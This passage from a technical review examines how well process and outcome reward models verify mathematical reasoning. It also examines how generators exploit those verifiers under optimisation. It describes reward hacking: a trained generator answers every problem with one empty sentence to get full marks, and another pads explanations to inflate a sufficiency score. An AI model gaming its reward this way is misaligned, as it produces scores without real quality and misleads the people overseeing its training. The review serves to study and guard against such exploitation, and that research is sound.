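Their theorem makes this more precise. Suppose the random error in the log of each step's score has an average variance of at least σ², errors more than *k* steps apart are uncorrelated, and the covariance of nearby errors is never below −ρ. For a solution with *T* steps, the expected squared error in the log of the total score Δ is then

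$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

The corresponding bound for an ORM doesn't grow with *T*, but only because the theorem assumes that the variance of the ORM's error stays below a fixed limit at every length. The proof also adds the logs of the step scores, which corresponds to the product rule, while the main experiments with the discriminative PRM used the minimum step score.

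The measurements only partly support this explanation. When Lee and colleagues sorted solutions by length, both PRMs were worse than the ORMs at predicting whether long solutions had the right answer. Across subjects, though, the correlation between the average number of steps and the gain over majority vote was −0.61 for the generative PRM and only −0.06 for the discriminative one. Length may explain the generative PRM's poor results, but it doesn't seem to explain why the discriminative PRM had no advantage.

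Poor labels may also explain why the discriminative PRM only tied with the ORM. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled the steps, since experts in law or medicine would have been expensive. When the researchers flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, the discriminative PRM got much worse. But there may be a simpler reason for the tie. The labelling model was given the correct answer and instructed to reject any step that contradicted it, so the step labels may contain little information that the answer labels don't.

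The generative PRM was robust to flipped labels in mathematics, so Lee and colleagues looked for its problem in the training data. They kept a written check only if its verdicts matched the labels. The generative ORM's checks needed only one correct verdict, on the answer, and 51% passed. The generative PRM's checks had to match the labels on every verdict up to the first error, so only 28% passed, and checks of long solutions were dropped most often. The generative PRM therefore trained on shorter solutions than it later had to judge. But when they relaxed the rule so that 45.5% passed, its accuracy on the Llama-3.1-8B candidates rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%. The relaxed rule removed about a third of the mismatch in length, so the small gain doesn't refute the length explanation, but it gives it little support.

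### What a right answer hides

None of these contests can show whether the winning candidate has a valid derivation. With 16/64, a verifier that always returned candidate B, which cancels the sixes, would score the same as one that always returned candidate A, which divides by 16. Multiple-choice questions make this worse, because a generator that guessed at random among ten options would have a right answer among its 16 attempts 81% of the time. The 85.9% in the last column is therefore weak evidence of how many sound solutions there were to find.

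A contest can even penalise a verifier for detecting an error. Candidate E found the cyclist's correct average speed, 4.8 km/h, despite an invalid step that the PRM scored at 0.20. Candidate G got 6 km/h, and its lowest step score was 0.55. If these are the only two candidates, the minimum rule selects G and the system gives a wrong answer. A verifier that missed the invalid step in E would have selected E and been marked correct.

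This affects how to read one of Lee and colleagues' main findings. They looked at the *ProcessBench* solutions with a right answer and at least one wrong step, which make up 15.3% of the collection. They call these "aha" solutions because, in their view, the generator made a mistake and then recovered. The ORMs did better on these solutions than the PRMs, and the researchers count this as a failure of PRMs.

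Zheng and colleagues' experts found flawed reasoning in all 521 of these solutions, but every solution has a right answer, so a verifier can improve its measured performance on this set only by accepting more of them. The ORMs are therefore the better choice here for someone who wants right answers, while the PRMs are better for someone who wants valid derivations, because they reject more of the flawed solutions.

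Whether a solution's answer depends on a mistake is determined by the steps that follow it. Solution E doesn't use its bad step to reach its answer, whereas B's answer comes directly from one. The experts marked only the first error in each solution, so their labels don't distinguish the two cases. The break and repair probabilities of Gan and colleagues could in principle distinguish them. Their verifier beat a strong open PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, by an average of 5.6% when used to guide a search through partial solutions, but this overall gain doesn't show that it identifies repairs correctly.

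Increasing model size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters also made the ORMs accept more of the flawed-correct solutions and the PRMs accept fewer. The ORM result is surprising because the mathematical ORMs in this study were trained to reject such solutions. Lee and colleagues labelled a training solution correct only if human readers had passed every step. The ORMs may have learned to judge the answer instead, which is enough to fit most of the labels in PRM800K.

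### Process verifiers that drift toward the answer

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports the same problem. Best-of-N scores didn't reliably show how badly verifiers trained on continuation labels locate errors, and the paper gives three reasons.

The generators often wrote flawed-correct solutions, so a contest scored by answers did not measure what the PRMs were supposed to do. Many PRMs also tolerated such solutions, which inflated their scores, as in the example with E and G. Several existing PRMs very often gave the lowest score in a solution to the step that states the final answer.

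Many systems rank candidates by their lowest step score, so it matters which step receives it. Suppose a PRM gives E's steps the scores 0.97, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.90. The last step has the lowest score, so E's rank depends on how plausible 4.8 km/h looks as an answer, and the invalid step has no effect. If this happens with most candidates, the PRM works as an ORM. Developers encourage this when they choose between versions of a PRM by their best-of-N scores, because they will pick a version that judges answers well.

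*Lessons* addresses this problem with consensus filtering. A language model judge looks for the first wrong step in each training solution, and the solution is kept only if the judge and the continuation labels agree on where the error is. This removes many bad labels. If the continuations after the cancelled sixes still reach the correct answer but the judge marks the cancellation as an error, the filter removes B from the training set.

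The filter can't easily supply the label that B should have had, though. A flawed-correct solution usually has a hard continuation label of 1 at every step. If the judge notices the error, it disagrees with those labels and the filter discards the solution. If the judge misses the error, the solution stays in the data, labelled as sound throughout. The filtered data will therefore contain few flawed-correct solutions marked as flawed, so the verifier has to learn about invalid steps from solutions that reached wrong answers.

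*Lessons* also recommends testing how well PRMs locate errors, as well as their best-of-N performance. *ProcessBench* does this by scoring a verifier on two groups of solutions. The verifier must identify the first wrong step in a solution with an error and report no error in a sound one. The final score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on the two groups, so a verifier that accepts every solution gets zero.

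### How many wrong steps get through

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compares verifiers on PRMBench, a collection of solutions with steps labelled right or wrong. The last column below divides the share of right steps that a verifier passes by the share of wrong steps it passes.

| Verifier | Right steps passed | Wrong steps passed | Ratio |
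|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% | 1.4 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 41.8% | 2.0 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% | 2.0 |

Qwen-PRM-7B, from the work described in *Lessons*, still passes more than two-thirds of the incorrect steps. GenPRM-7B catches far more incorrect steps, but it also rejects almost half of the correct ones.

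These ratios are low compared with what selection requires. Suppose a system accepts a solution only if the verifier passes every step, and the verdicts are independent. Qwen-PRM-7B would then accept 62% of valid ten-step solutions and 45% of ten-step solutions with one wrong step, again a ratio of 1.4. On Omni-MATH, a ratio of 1.4 would raise the valid share from 48% to only 56%, and a ratio of 2 would raise it to 65%. Reaching 95% would take a ratio of about 20.

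Four of the five verifiers are small, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current frontier models may do much better. Models already differed widely when *ProcessBench* appeared in December 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 87.9 on locating errors, while GPT-4o scored 61.9. *ProcessBench* uses errors that generators made in their own solutions, so its scores aren't directly comparable with PRMBench scores.

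Agrawal and colleagues attribute the excess of passed steps to an imbalance in the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, because even a failed solution usually contains several good steps before its first mistake. If a verifier can't classify a plausible-looking step as right or wrong, it therefore minimises its cross-entropy loss by giving the step a score of about 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, it will pass every such step.

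Their training method, PRISM, replaces the separate labels with comparisons. Each training example contains one beginning of a solution and two possible next steps, one right and one wrong. If the verifier scores them *r*₊ and *r*₋, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_+ - r_-), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The loss is 0.69 if the two steps score the same, 0.13 if the right step scores 2 higher, and 2.13 if the wrong step scores 2 higher. Every example contains one right step and one wrong step, so a verifier can no longer lower its loss by scoring every step high.

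PRM800K provides only about 26,000 such pairs. Agrawal and colleagues bring the total to about 220,000 by using a later step from the same solution as the wrong next step. In the cyclist problem, the verifier might be given "The way out takes 12/6 = 2 hours" followed immediately by "Her average speed is 24/5 = 4.8 km/h", which is true but not yet established by the earlier steps.

This should help against Mang and colleagues' Miracle Steps. It is less obviously useful against the cancelled sixes, where the step is invalid but comes in a natural place. Most of the added pairs train the verifier on order, and only the original pairs directly compare right steps with wrong ones.

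PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps accepted as correct on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%, a large improvement that still leaves nearly half of them undetected. Agrawal and colleagues also report gains of up to 33% in best-of-N accuracy.

### Changing what the verifier reads

Detection scores measure how often a verifier is right, but not what affects the score it gives. To study this, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the question, replaced its numbers with random ones, or swapped in a question from another problem. They also tested deleting the first or second half of the steps, or everything except the final answer. For each change, they measured how much the score changed and how well best-of-N still worked.

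Removing only the question generally changed the reward models' scores least, and it also changed the ranking of candidates least. Putting random numbers in the question changed the scores a great deal, especially on GSM8K, as did deleting all the steps. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent and hardly need to understand the problem.

The table shows average accuracy over four mathematical test sets for three of their verifiers. The first column uses 16 candidates and the others use 8. The Skywork verifier selected from candidates generated by a mathematical model, while the Llama verifiers selected from those generated by a much weaker general model.

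| What the verifier read | Skywork PRM (1.5B) | Llama ORM (8B) | Llama PRM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one sample, no selection) | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| No question | 66.1% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| First half of the steps missing | 65.5% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Second half of the steps missing | 64.6% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Question from another problem | 65.4% | 24.0% | 23.2% |

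The claim that the question hardly matters fits the Skywork verifier best. Removing the question reduced its gain by 0.4 points, although that was about a fifth of the 2.1-point total. The Llama ORM lost 3.0 points of its 10.4-point gain, the same amount it lost when the first half of every solution was deleted. When the question was replaced with one from another problem, selection by either Llama verifier was worse than taking a single sample.

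A verifier may also do well without the question because it can reconstruct most of the question from the solution. The steps "The way out takes 12/6 = 2 hours" and "The way back takes 12/4 = 3 hours" reveal nearly everything about the cyclist's trip. A verifier is also right to lower its score when the numbers in the question change, since the solution no longer answers the question. These results are compatible with a verifier that checks solutions against the problem when it is given the problem.

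A verifier can't detect a misreading of the question without seeing the question. Suppose a solution takes the return speed as 3 km/h and correctly calculates 24/6 = 4 km/h. Every line follows from the one before, and only the question shows that the 3 is wrong. A verifier that checked only for coherence would pass this solution, along with many of the invalid derivations that Puduppully and colleagues found in solutions with correct answers.

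Xu and colleagues cut steps and paired solutions with the wrong questions, but they didn't try the most informative change, which is to replace a valid step with an invalid one while keeping the answer the same. Their evidence therefore doesn't fully support the title's contrast between consistency and causality. For the PRMs, they also used only the score at the final step, which makes a PRM behave more like an ORM. Another rule for combining scores might have been more sensitive to missing steps.

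Lee and colleagues came closer to testing this with their flawed-correct solutions. They kept the last step, which contains the answer, and replaced all the others with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' performance fell sharply, and more so for the 7-billion-parameter versions than for the smaller ones. Their scores therefore did not depend only on a memorised answer. But steps from other solutions can be obviously out of place, and a verifier can detect this without being able to tell a valid step from a subtle error.

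### Checking the steps or solving the problem again

A generative verifier can also reach a verdict by solving the problem itself and comparing its answer with the candidate's. This works well for finding wrong answers, but the verifier will accept B as readily as A, because both end in 1/4.

Written checks can mix the two methods. Lee and colleagues reproduce one from the training data for their generative ORM. The solution being checked concludes that a shopper has no legal duty to warn a stranger that a display case is about to fall on her. The check first reviews the solution's reasons for dismissing other options. It then raises the possibility that some jurisdictions impose such a duty when helping is safe, recalls that the common law traditionally doesn't, and accepts the solution because its conclusion agrees. The verdict therefore rests largely on the checker's own answer.

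Comparing verifiers with solvers gives indirect evidence. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that models that are better at solving problems are generally better at verifying solutions, though the relationship varies with the difficulty of the problem. One would expect this whether verifiers solve the problem again or check each step, since someone who can't do algebra can't check it.

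Flawed-correct solutions can distinguish the two explanations, because a verifier that only compares answers will accept them and one that checks steps should reject them. On the 521 such solutions in *ProcessBench*, the generative ORM accepted more than the generative PRM did, although both started from the same base model and wrote out their reasoning. One difference is that the ORM's prompt ends with a question about whether the answer is correct, while the PRM's requires a ruling on each step. Asking about the steps seems to make a verifier more likely to check them, even if it still misses many errors.

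If verifiers often solve the problem again, it matters whether they make the same mistakes as the generator. Suppose a generator wrongly gives the cyclist's average speed as 6 km/h, and two verifiers each find the correct answer 80% of the time. One comes from an unrelated family of models, and its wrong answers vary, so it gets 6 km/h only 5% of the time. The other is related to the generator, and whenever it goes wrong it makes the same assumption and gets 6 km/h. Although both are equally accurate, the related verifier accepts the wrong solution 20% of the time, four times as often as the unrelated one.

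This fits Lu and colleagues' finding in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that better solvers are more likely to accept wrong solutions, but only those from themselves or related models, possibly because the mistakes a strong model family still makes are ones its members share. Lu and colleagues also found that post-training made models less useful for checking their own solutions but more useful for checking those of other families.

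A verifier that shares the generator's approach could also miss flaws in derivations that lead to right answers. If both models learned to infer a general rule from three cases, the verifier may accept a derivation that does this. Lu and colleagues counted right and wrong answers, so they didn't test this possibility.

Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers detect errors by weak generators more easily than errors by strong ones. As a result, a weak generator can come close to a stronger one when both use the same verifier. In one case, verification closed about three-quarters of the performance gap between the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

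Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their generative ORM improved on majority vote by 16.9 points with SmolLM3-3B as the generator, but by only 4.0 points with Llama-3.1-70B. The stronger generator left less room for improvement, but the verifier also closed a smaller share of the gap between majority vote and a perfect answer check, 22% compared with 48% for the small model. Acceptance rates measured on a weak generator's mistakes are therefore likely to be too optimistic for a stronger generator.

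### Ranking without certifying

A verifier can score individual steps poorly and still be useful for choosing between solutions. Suppose a PRM scores most correct steps around 0.97 and most wrong ones around 0.80. With a threshold of 0.5, it passes nearly all of them and would look almost useless by the measure in the PRMBench table. But the gap is large enough for it to return A when it compares A with B. Xu and colleagues suggest that current reward models may be better at ranking solutions than at verifying their logic, and PRISM's loss trains this kind of comparison.

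Human marking supports this defence. Uesato and colleagues' ORM learned only from final answers, so there was little reason to trust it to certify a derivation. Selecting with it still cut the trace error rate on GSM8K by more than half.

However, a ranking can only put a valid derivation first if the generator has written one. If 5% of a generator's solutions to a hard problem are valid and 10% are flawed-correct, a batch of 16 has a 44% chance of containing no valid solution, and a 37% chance of containing no valid solution but at least one flawed-correct one. In the latter case, a verifier that ranks perfectly by answer and then by validity will return a flawed-correct solution, and the ranking won't show that it is flawed. To withhold it, the verifier would have to reject every candidate, which requires judging validity on an absolute scale.

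## What happens when candidates are optimised against a verifier

Most of the tests so far used solutions that had not been selected or optimised for a high verifier score. A system that draws hundreds of candidates, or trains its generator on the verifier's scores, searches much harder for whatever scores well. This can lead to verifier exploitation, where the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

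Drawing more candidates applies the least optimisation pressure, since the generator stays the same. Letting the verifier prune unfinished solutions applies more, and training the generator on the verifier's scores applies the most.

### Drawing more candidates

Cobbe and colleagues saw an early sign of exploitation in 2021. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy on GSM8K rose up to about 400 candidates per problem, then began to fall. They suspected that larger batches were more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scored highly, as in the earlier calculation with one such solution in 1,000. A better verifier may remain useful with more candidates. Lightman and colleagues' PRM still beat majority vote with 1,860 candidates per problem.

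Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the whole curve. Human judgements of so many samples would have cost too much, so they let one large reward model stand in for the true standard and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a generator's responses to general instructions against a small model and scored the results with the large one. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and fell. For best-of-N, the large model's score followed

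$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the system's output and the generator's own, and α and β are constants fitted to each small reward model. For reinforcement learning the fitted curve was *d*(α − β log *d*), with different constants.

If α is 1 and β is 0.3, the true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) = 1.67, a divergence of 2.8 nats, which best-of-N reaches at about N = 43. The score does not fall back to its starting level until *d* = 3.33, when N is about 180,000. Best-of-N loses its gains slowly because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. Larger reward models delayed the decline but did not prevent it. The constants don't carry over to mathematics, and the "true" standard was also a learned model, but later work on exploitation starts from this curve.

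Drawing more samples can also help less than expected even when performance doesn't decline. In *Inference Scaling fLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied systems that generate code repeatedly until it passes a set of tests. The verifier is an ordinary program that runs the code on a few inputs. A function that wrongly treats every fourth year as a leap year might pass if the tests include 2023 and 2024 but not 1900. Stroebl and colleagues checked the accepted code against much larger test sets and found that weaker models produced more of these false successes.

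Resampling can't remove these false successes, as with the answer check earlier, because on any one problem a later accepted attempt is no more likely to be correct than the first. Stroebl and colleagues found that, for this reason, a weak model could not always match a single attempt by a strong one, even with unlimited samples. When they penalised accepting wrong code, the best number of attempts was small. The first few attempts solve most of the easy problems, and an accepted solution to a remaining problem is more likely to be a false success.

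### Letting the verifier guide a search

A verifier has more influence if it acts before the solutions are finished. In step-level beam search, the generator writes several versions of the next step, the verifier scores the partial solutions, and only the best few continue. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared this with repeated sampling that produced the same number of finished solutions, using 7-billion-parameter generators. Some searches used a process reward model (PRM), and others used an outcome value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will reach the right answer.

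Measured by coverage (pass@N) over the finished solutions, PRM-guided search beat plain sampling on GSM8K by more than 20% with a single solution. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5%. On MATH, plain sampling overtook search with the value model at only four solutions.

The table gives the difference in coverage between search and plain sampling for the DeepSeekMath generator. Positive numbers favour search.

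| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6% | −3.1% | +8.5% | −11.6% |
| Level 3 | +21.3% | −15.6% | +12.1% | −42.5% |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0% | −23.9% | +2.5% | −37.8% |
| Level 5, with no level 5 problems in training | +1.2% | −32.8% | +5.0% | −39.1% |

Search usually does worst on hard problems, where people most want its help, because it prunes partial solutions. If the verifier ranks a bad opening above all the good ones, every surviving solution starts from that opening, and finishing 32 of them instead of one adds little. Plain sampling avoids this problem because it never discards a partial solution. Yu and colleagues found that in 77% to 89% of failed searches using the value model, the verifier had at some step discarded every partial solution that could still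 have reached the right answer.

Coverage assumes someone can recognise the right answer among the 32. A user who can't would need a verifier to choose, so these results don't show that plain sampling would give that user better answers. They also don't measure whether the reasoning is valid. Coverage counts right answers, and a partial solution counted as workable if it would have earned a hard continuation label of 1.

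### Training on a process reward model

Training can lead a generator to write solutions it would almost never have written before. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) first tested two PRMs on altered solutions from *ProcessBench*, then trained a generator against PRM scores. The first stage resembles the tests by Xu and colleagues, but Tiwari and colleagues also inserted an unfounded assumption into some solutions, such as that two numbers both exceed 20, and left the rest of the solution unchanged.

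| Change | Average change in score, Qwen PRM (7B) | Average change in score, Skywork PRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question from another problem | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Inserting an assumption into a solution comes close to the test that Xu and colleagues left out, breaking the derivation while keeping the answer. The Qwen PRM usually gave these solutions much lower scores, but it did not penalise a substantial number of them at all. The Skywork PRM's scores barely changed on average.

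The results for mismatched questions are harder to interpret because the paper's text and table disagree. According to the text, the Skywork PRM reliably penalises a solution paired with the wrong question, typically lowering its score by about 0.8, while the Qwen PRM mostly fails to detect the mismatch. But the table gives Skywork an average drop of only 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more. Whether the text or the table is right, at least one of the PRMs often gave a high score to a solution to a different problem.

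For the second stage, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on the 2024 AIME problems with a PRM's score as the only reward. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of solutions to each problem, then makes those scoring above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In the run with a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, about one problem in 30. In the run with the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

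The generator exploited the two PRMs in different ways. The Skywork PRM estimates the chance of success, and the generator learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. The Qwen PRM detects wrong steps, and the training combined its scores with the minimum rule. The generator learned to answer every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which got full marks because it contains no error. The minimum rule doesn't test whether a solution establishes an answer, as a valid derivation must.

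The Qwen PRM had reacted far more strongly to inserted assumptions than the Skywork PRM, yet training completely defeated only the Qwen PRM. A verifier can therefore be sensitive to planted errors and still be unsafe to train against.

Similarly, rephrasing ordinary solutions barely changed either PRM's scores. Tiwari and colleagues then rephrased solutions from the generator trained against the smaller Skywork PRM. Training had raised its average score on 2025 AIME problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing cut it to 0.472. They attribute the lost 0.169, or 43% of the gain, to style. The remaining 57% survived rephrasing, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems hardly changed. In a separate test, text optimised to raise scores pushed the smallest PRM's scores on flawed solutions close to the maximum but had little effect on the two larger PRMs.

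The generator was very weak for these problems, which limits what the training runs show. A model that almost never solves an AIME problem has few good solutions to learn from, so exploiting the PRM may be the only way it can raise its score. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) used the same Qwen PRM to train generators on easier problems. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter generator on PRM scores alone gave an average accuracy of 10.0% over six benchmarks, compared with 24.8% for training on an answer check. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, the figures were 40.9% and 42.0%, so the stronger generator gained nothing from the PRM but didn't collapse.

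### Training where a program knows the true quality

None of these runs measured the reasoning itself. The preprint *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures it on a narrow task in which a program can score every explanation exactly. In this task, an access policy allows or blocks a software agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. The model states the decision and cites the features responsible for it.

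There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so a program can find every minimal sufficient reason. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the values of the others, but would not if any feature were removed from the set. The exact reward is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that belong to such a set) and recall (the share of such a set that the explanation cites), with deductions for excessive length and a wrong decision.

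Suppose a policy blocks an upload because the destination is external and the file contains passwords. The table compares the exact reward with two weaker verifiers, one that checks only the decision and one that checks sufficiency, meaning whether the cited features are enough to guarantee the decision.

| Features cited | Decision only | Sufficiency | Exact reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination and file contents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
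| All ten | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| User's role | 1 | Low | 0 |

Before training any model, Arunkumar and colleagues tested the verifiers on constructed explanations of known quality for 60 decisions. They measured selection error, the chance that a verifier ranks the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. The decision-only verifier had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance. The sufficiency verifier had an error of 0.208 because it can't detect padding.

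They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each verifier. At the start of training, the model's explanations of unfamiliar policies had a true quality of 0.731.

| Verifier used for training | Verifier's score afterwards | True quality afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward (average of two runs) | Same as true quality | 0.871 |
| Decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Recall without precision | 0.974 | 0.692 |
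| Sufficiency | 0.940 | 0.667 |

The model trained on sufficiency learned to pad its explanations. In one late explanation, it cited eight features when only three determined the decision. A second run ended even lower, at 0.639. Judged only by the verifier's score, training would have seemed to go very well.

The decision-only verifier failed mostly because it gave the model too little to learn from, whereas the sufficiency check trained it to do the wrong thing. Almost every explanation already stated the right decision, so all the explanations in a group usually got the same score, and GRPO learns only from differences in score within a group. In 137 of the 150 steps, the reward gave the model no signal. The small drop from 0.731 to 0.714 is within the margin of error.

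In ten further runs with other software, settings and models, training on sufficiency always ended below training on the exact reward, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the gaps ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and none of the explanations that Arunkumar and colleagues tested accounted for the difference. They trained no model above 4 billion parameters, and citing features is much simpler than writing a proof. The exact reward compares the cited features with the policy's real reasons, not with whatever led the model to its decision, so it doesn't measure causal dependence.

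Even an exact reward can mislead on a different task. When the trained models explained decisions by real published policies, the model that had learned to pad its explanations got the highest overall score, 0.779. It cited nearly every feature, and on those policies the gain in recall outweighed the loss of precision.

### The case that answer rewards favour valid reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding a model only for correct final answers also improves its reasoning. Their theorem assumes that valid reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, an assumption they call the Logic Prior.

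GRPO gives each solution an advantage that determines how strongly training favours it:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *R*ᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The theorem also assumes that the group is large and contains both right and wrong answers. If *p* is the share of solutions with valid reasoning, the average advantages are

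$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid \text{valid}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid \text{flawed}] = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} < 0$$

Wen and colleagues conclude that training makes valid reasoning steadily more common, although the reward never looks at it.

In the earlier easy problem, 30% of solutions are valid, 10% are flawed-correct and 60% are wrong. Valid solutions always get the right answer and flawed ones do so one time in seven, so α is 1 and β is 0.14. The average advantage is +1.22 for valid solutions and −0.52 for flawed ones. The −0.52 combines −0.82 for solutions with wrong answers and +1.22 for flawed-correct solutions, which get the same advantage as valid ones.

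As the earlier calculation showed, ideal training on the answer check would raise the share of valid solutions from 30% to 75%, a large improvement, as the theorem predicts. But the ratio of valid to flawed-correct solutions would stay the same, so 75% of the solutions that pass the check would be valid both before and after training. The theorem concerns the share of valid reasoning among all solutions, which can rise while P(valid | accepted) stays the same.

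The stated assumptions also don't guarantee that valid reasoning becomes steadily more common. Suppose a generator can write only three solutions to a problem: a valid one with probability 0.3, a flawed-correct one with probability 0.6 and a wrong one with probability 0.1. The Logic Prior holds, since α is 1 and β is 0.86. Each solution has its own logit, the adjustable number from which the model computes its probability. A gradient step changes each logit in proportion to the solution's probability times its advantage. Without the common factor 1/σ, the changes are 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.1 × (−0.9) = −0.09. A solution becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average, which here is 0.036. The valid solution therefore becomes less likely despite its positive advantage, because the flawed-correct one's logit rises more. Real generators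 share parameters across many problems, so this may seldom happen, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the Logic Prior can fail. A model may have learned a mistaken belief that happens to give right answers on some problems, and training would then reinforce that belief.

Other researchers had found that, given enough attempts at each problem, a model's pass@K before answer training catches up with its pass@K afterwards. They inferred that training only speeds up finding solutions that the model could already write. Wen and colleagues, whose experiments respond to this objection, argue that with so many attempts, the untrained model gets credit for lucky guesses.

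In one of their examples, the task is to find the greatest number that is less than the squared diagonal BD² of every rhombus with its corners on a certain hyperbola and its centre at the origin. The untrained model wrongly assumes that the rhombus is a square, which would make the squared diagonal 960. It then puts a corner in the wrong place for a square of that size, which halves the value to 480, the right answer.

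Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the answer is right and the reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) is valid. If *D* of *G* sampled solutions meet both conditions, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts does is

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the untrained Qwen2.5-32B caught up with the trained version on ordinary pass@K, but the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-Pass@K at every *K* up to 1,024. That lead was smaller on easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. It also disappeared at large *K* when the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning.

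An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, checking each solution three times, because there were too many solutions for people to read. The judge's errors matter more as *K* grows. If it wrongly passes 5% of solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, a model that writes 20 such solutions to one problem has a 64% chance of getting credit for valid reasoning it never produced. Requiring all three checks to agree reduces this risk, but less than independent checks would, because the same model makes all three.

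Such errors would mostly help the untrained model, which made more lucky guesses, so they would understate the trained model's lead. The lead would be spurious if the judge wrongly rejected the untrained model's valid solutions. Wen and colleagues checked for this by manually inspecting cases where the ordinary measure was slightly above zero and theirs was exactly zero. Answer training might also teach a model to write in a way that hides its errors from the judge, but the judge played no part in the training, so nothing directly rewarded the model for fooling it.

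The strongest evidence for their view comes from a training run they followed step by step. Among solutions with right answers, the share that the judge rated valid rose during training. The example with fixed proportions doesn't predict this rise. It probably happened because the model applies the same methods to many problems. Cancelling digits fails an answer check on most other fractions, so the model may stop using it for 16/64 too.

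Wen and colleagues also used solutions from different stages of the run to train fresh copies of the original model. Training on later solutions produced more accurate models, even when the judge had found errors in those solutions. This suggests the later solutions contained more useful reasoning, although the test again scored only final answers.

After 400 steps, the model answered most of the training questions correctly almost every time, but for the median question, the judge considered only about 70% of the solutions with correct answers valid. Once every answer in a group is right, all the advantages are zero, so an answer check can't remove the remaining flaws in the reasoning. This is compatible with Uesato and colleagues' finding on GSM8K that answer-based training left the imitating generator's trace error rate about the same. Answer rewards can teach a generator much valid reasoning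 when it starts with many wrong answers, but they lose their effect as those answers disappear.

### Combining answer checks with process scores

If an answer check can't detect bad reasoning and a PRM is easy to exploit, an obvious remedy is to use both. *VeriGate* does this but gives priority to the answer check. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, it trains with ordinary GRPO. It uses the PRM only when every answer in the group is wrong, which happens often. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter generator failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH problems.

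In those groups, each step's credit is the sum of the PRM's scores for that step and all later ones. The method then subtracts the group's average credit and divides by the standard deviation. If the generator starts using a phrase that raises every credit in the group by the same amount, the subtraction cancels the gain, but a phrase that raises only some of them would still be rewarded.

The table gives the average accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter generator over six benchmarks, by training reward.

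| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check alone | 24.8% |
| PRM alone, product of step scores | 10.0% |
| PRM alone, credit for each step | 21.7% |
| Answer check, with the PRM product when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| Answer check, with credit for each step when all answers are wrong (*VeriGate*) | 27.8% |

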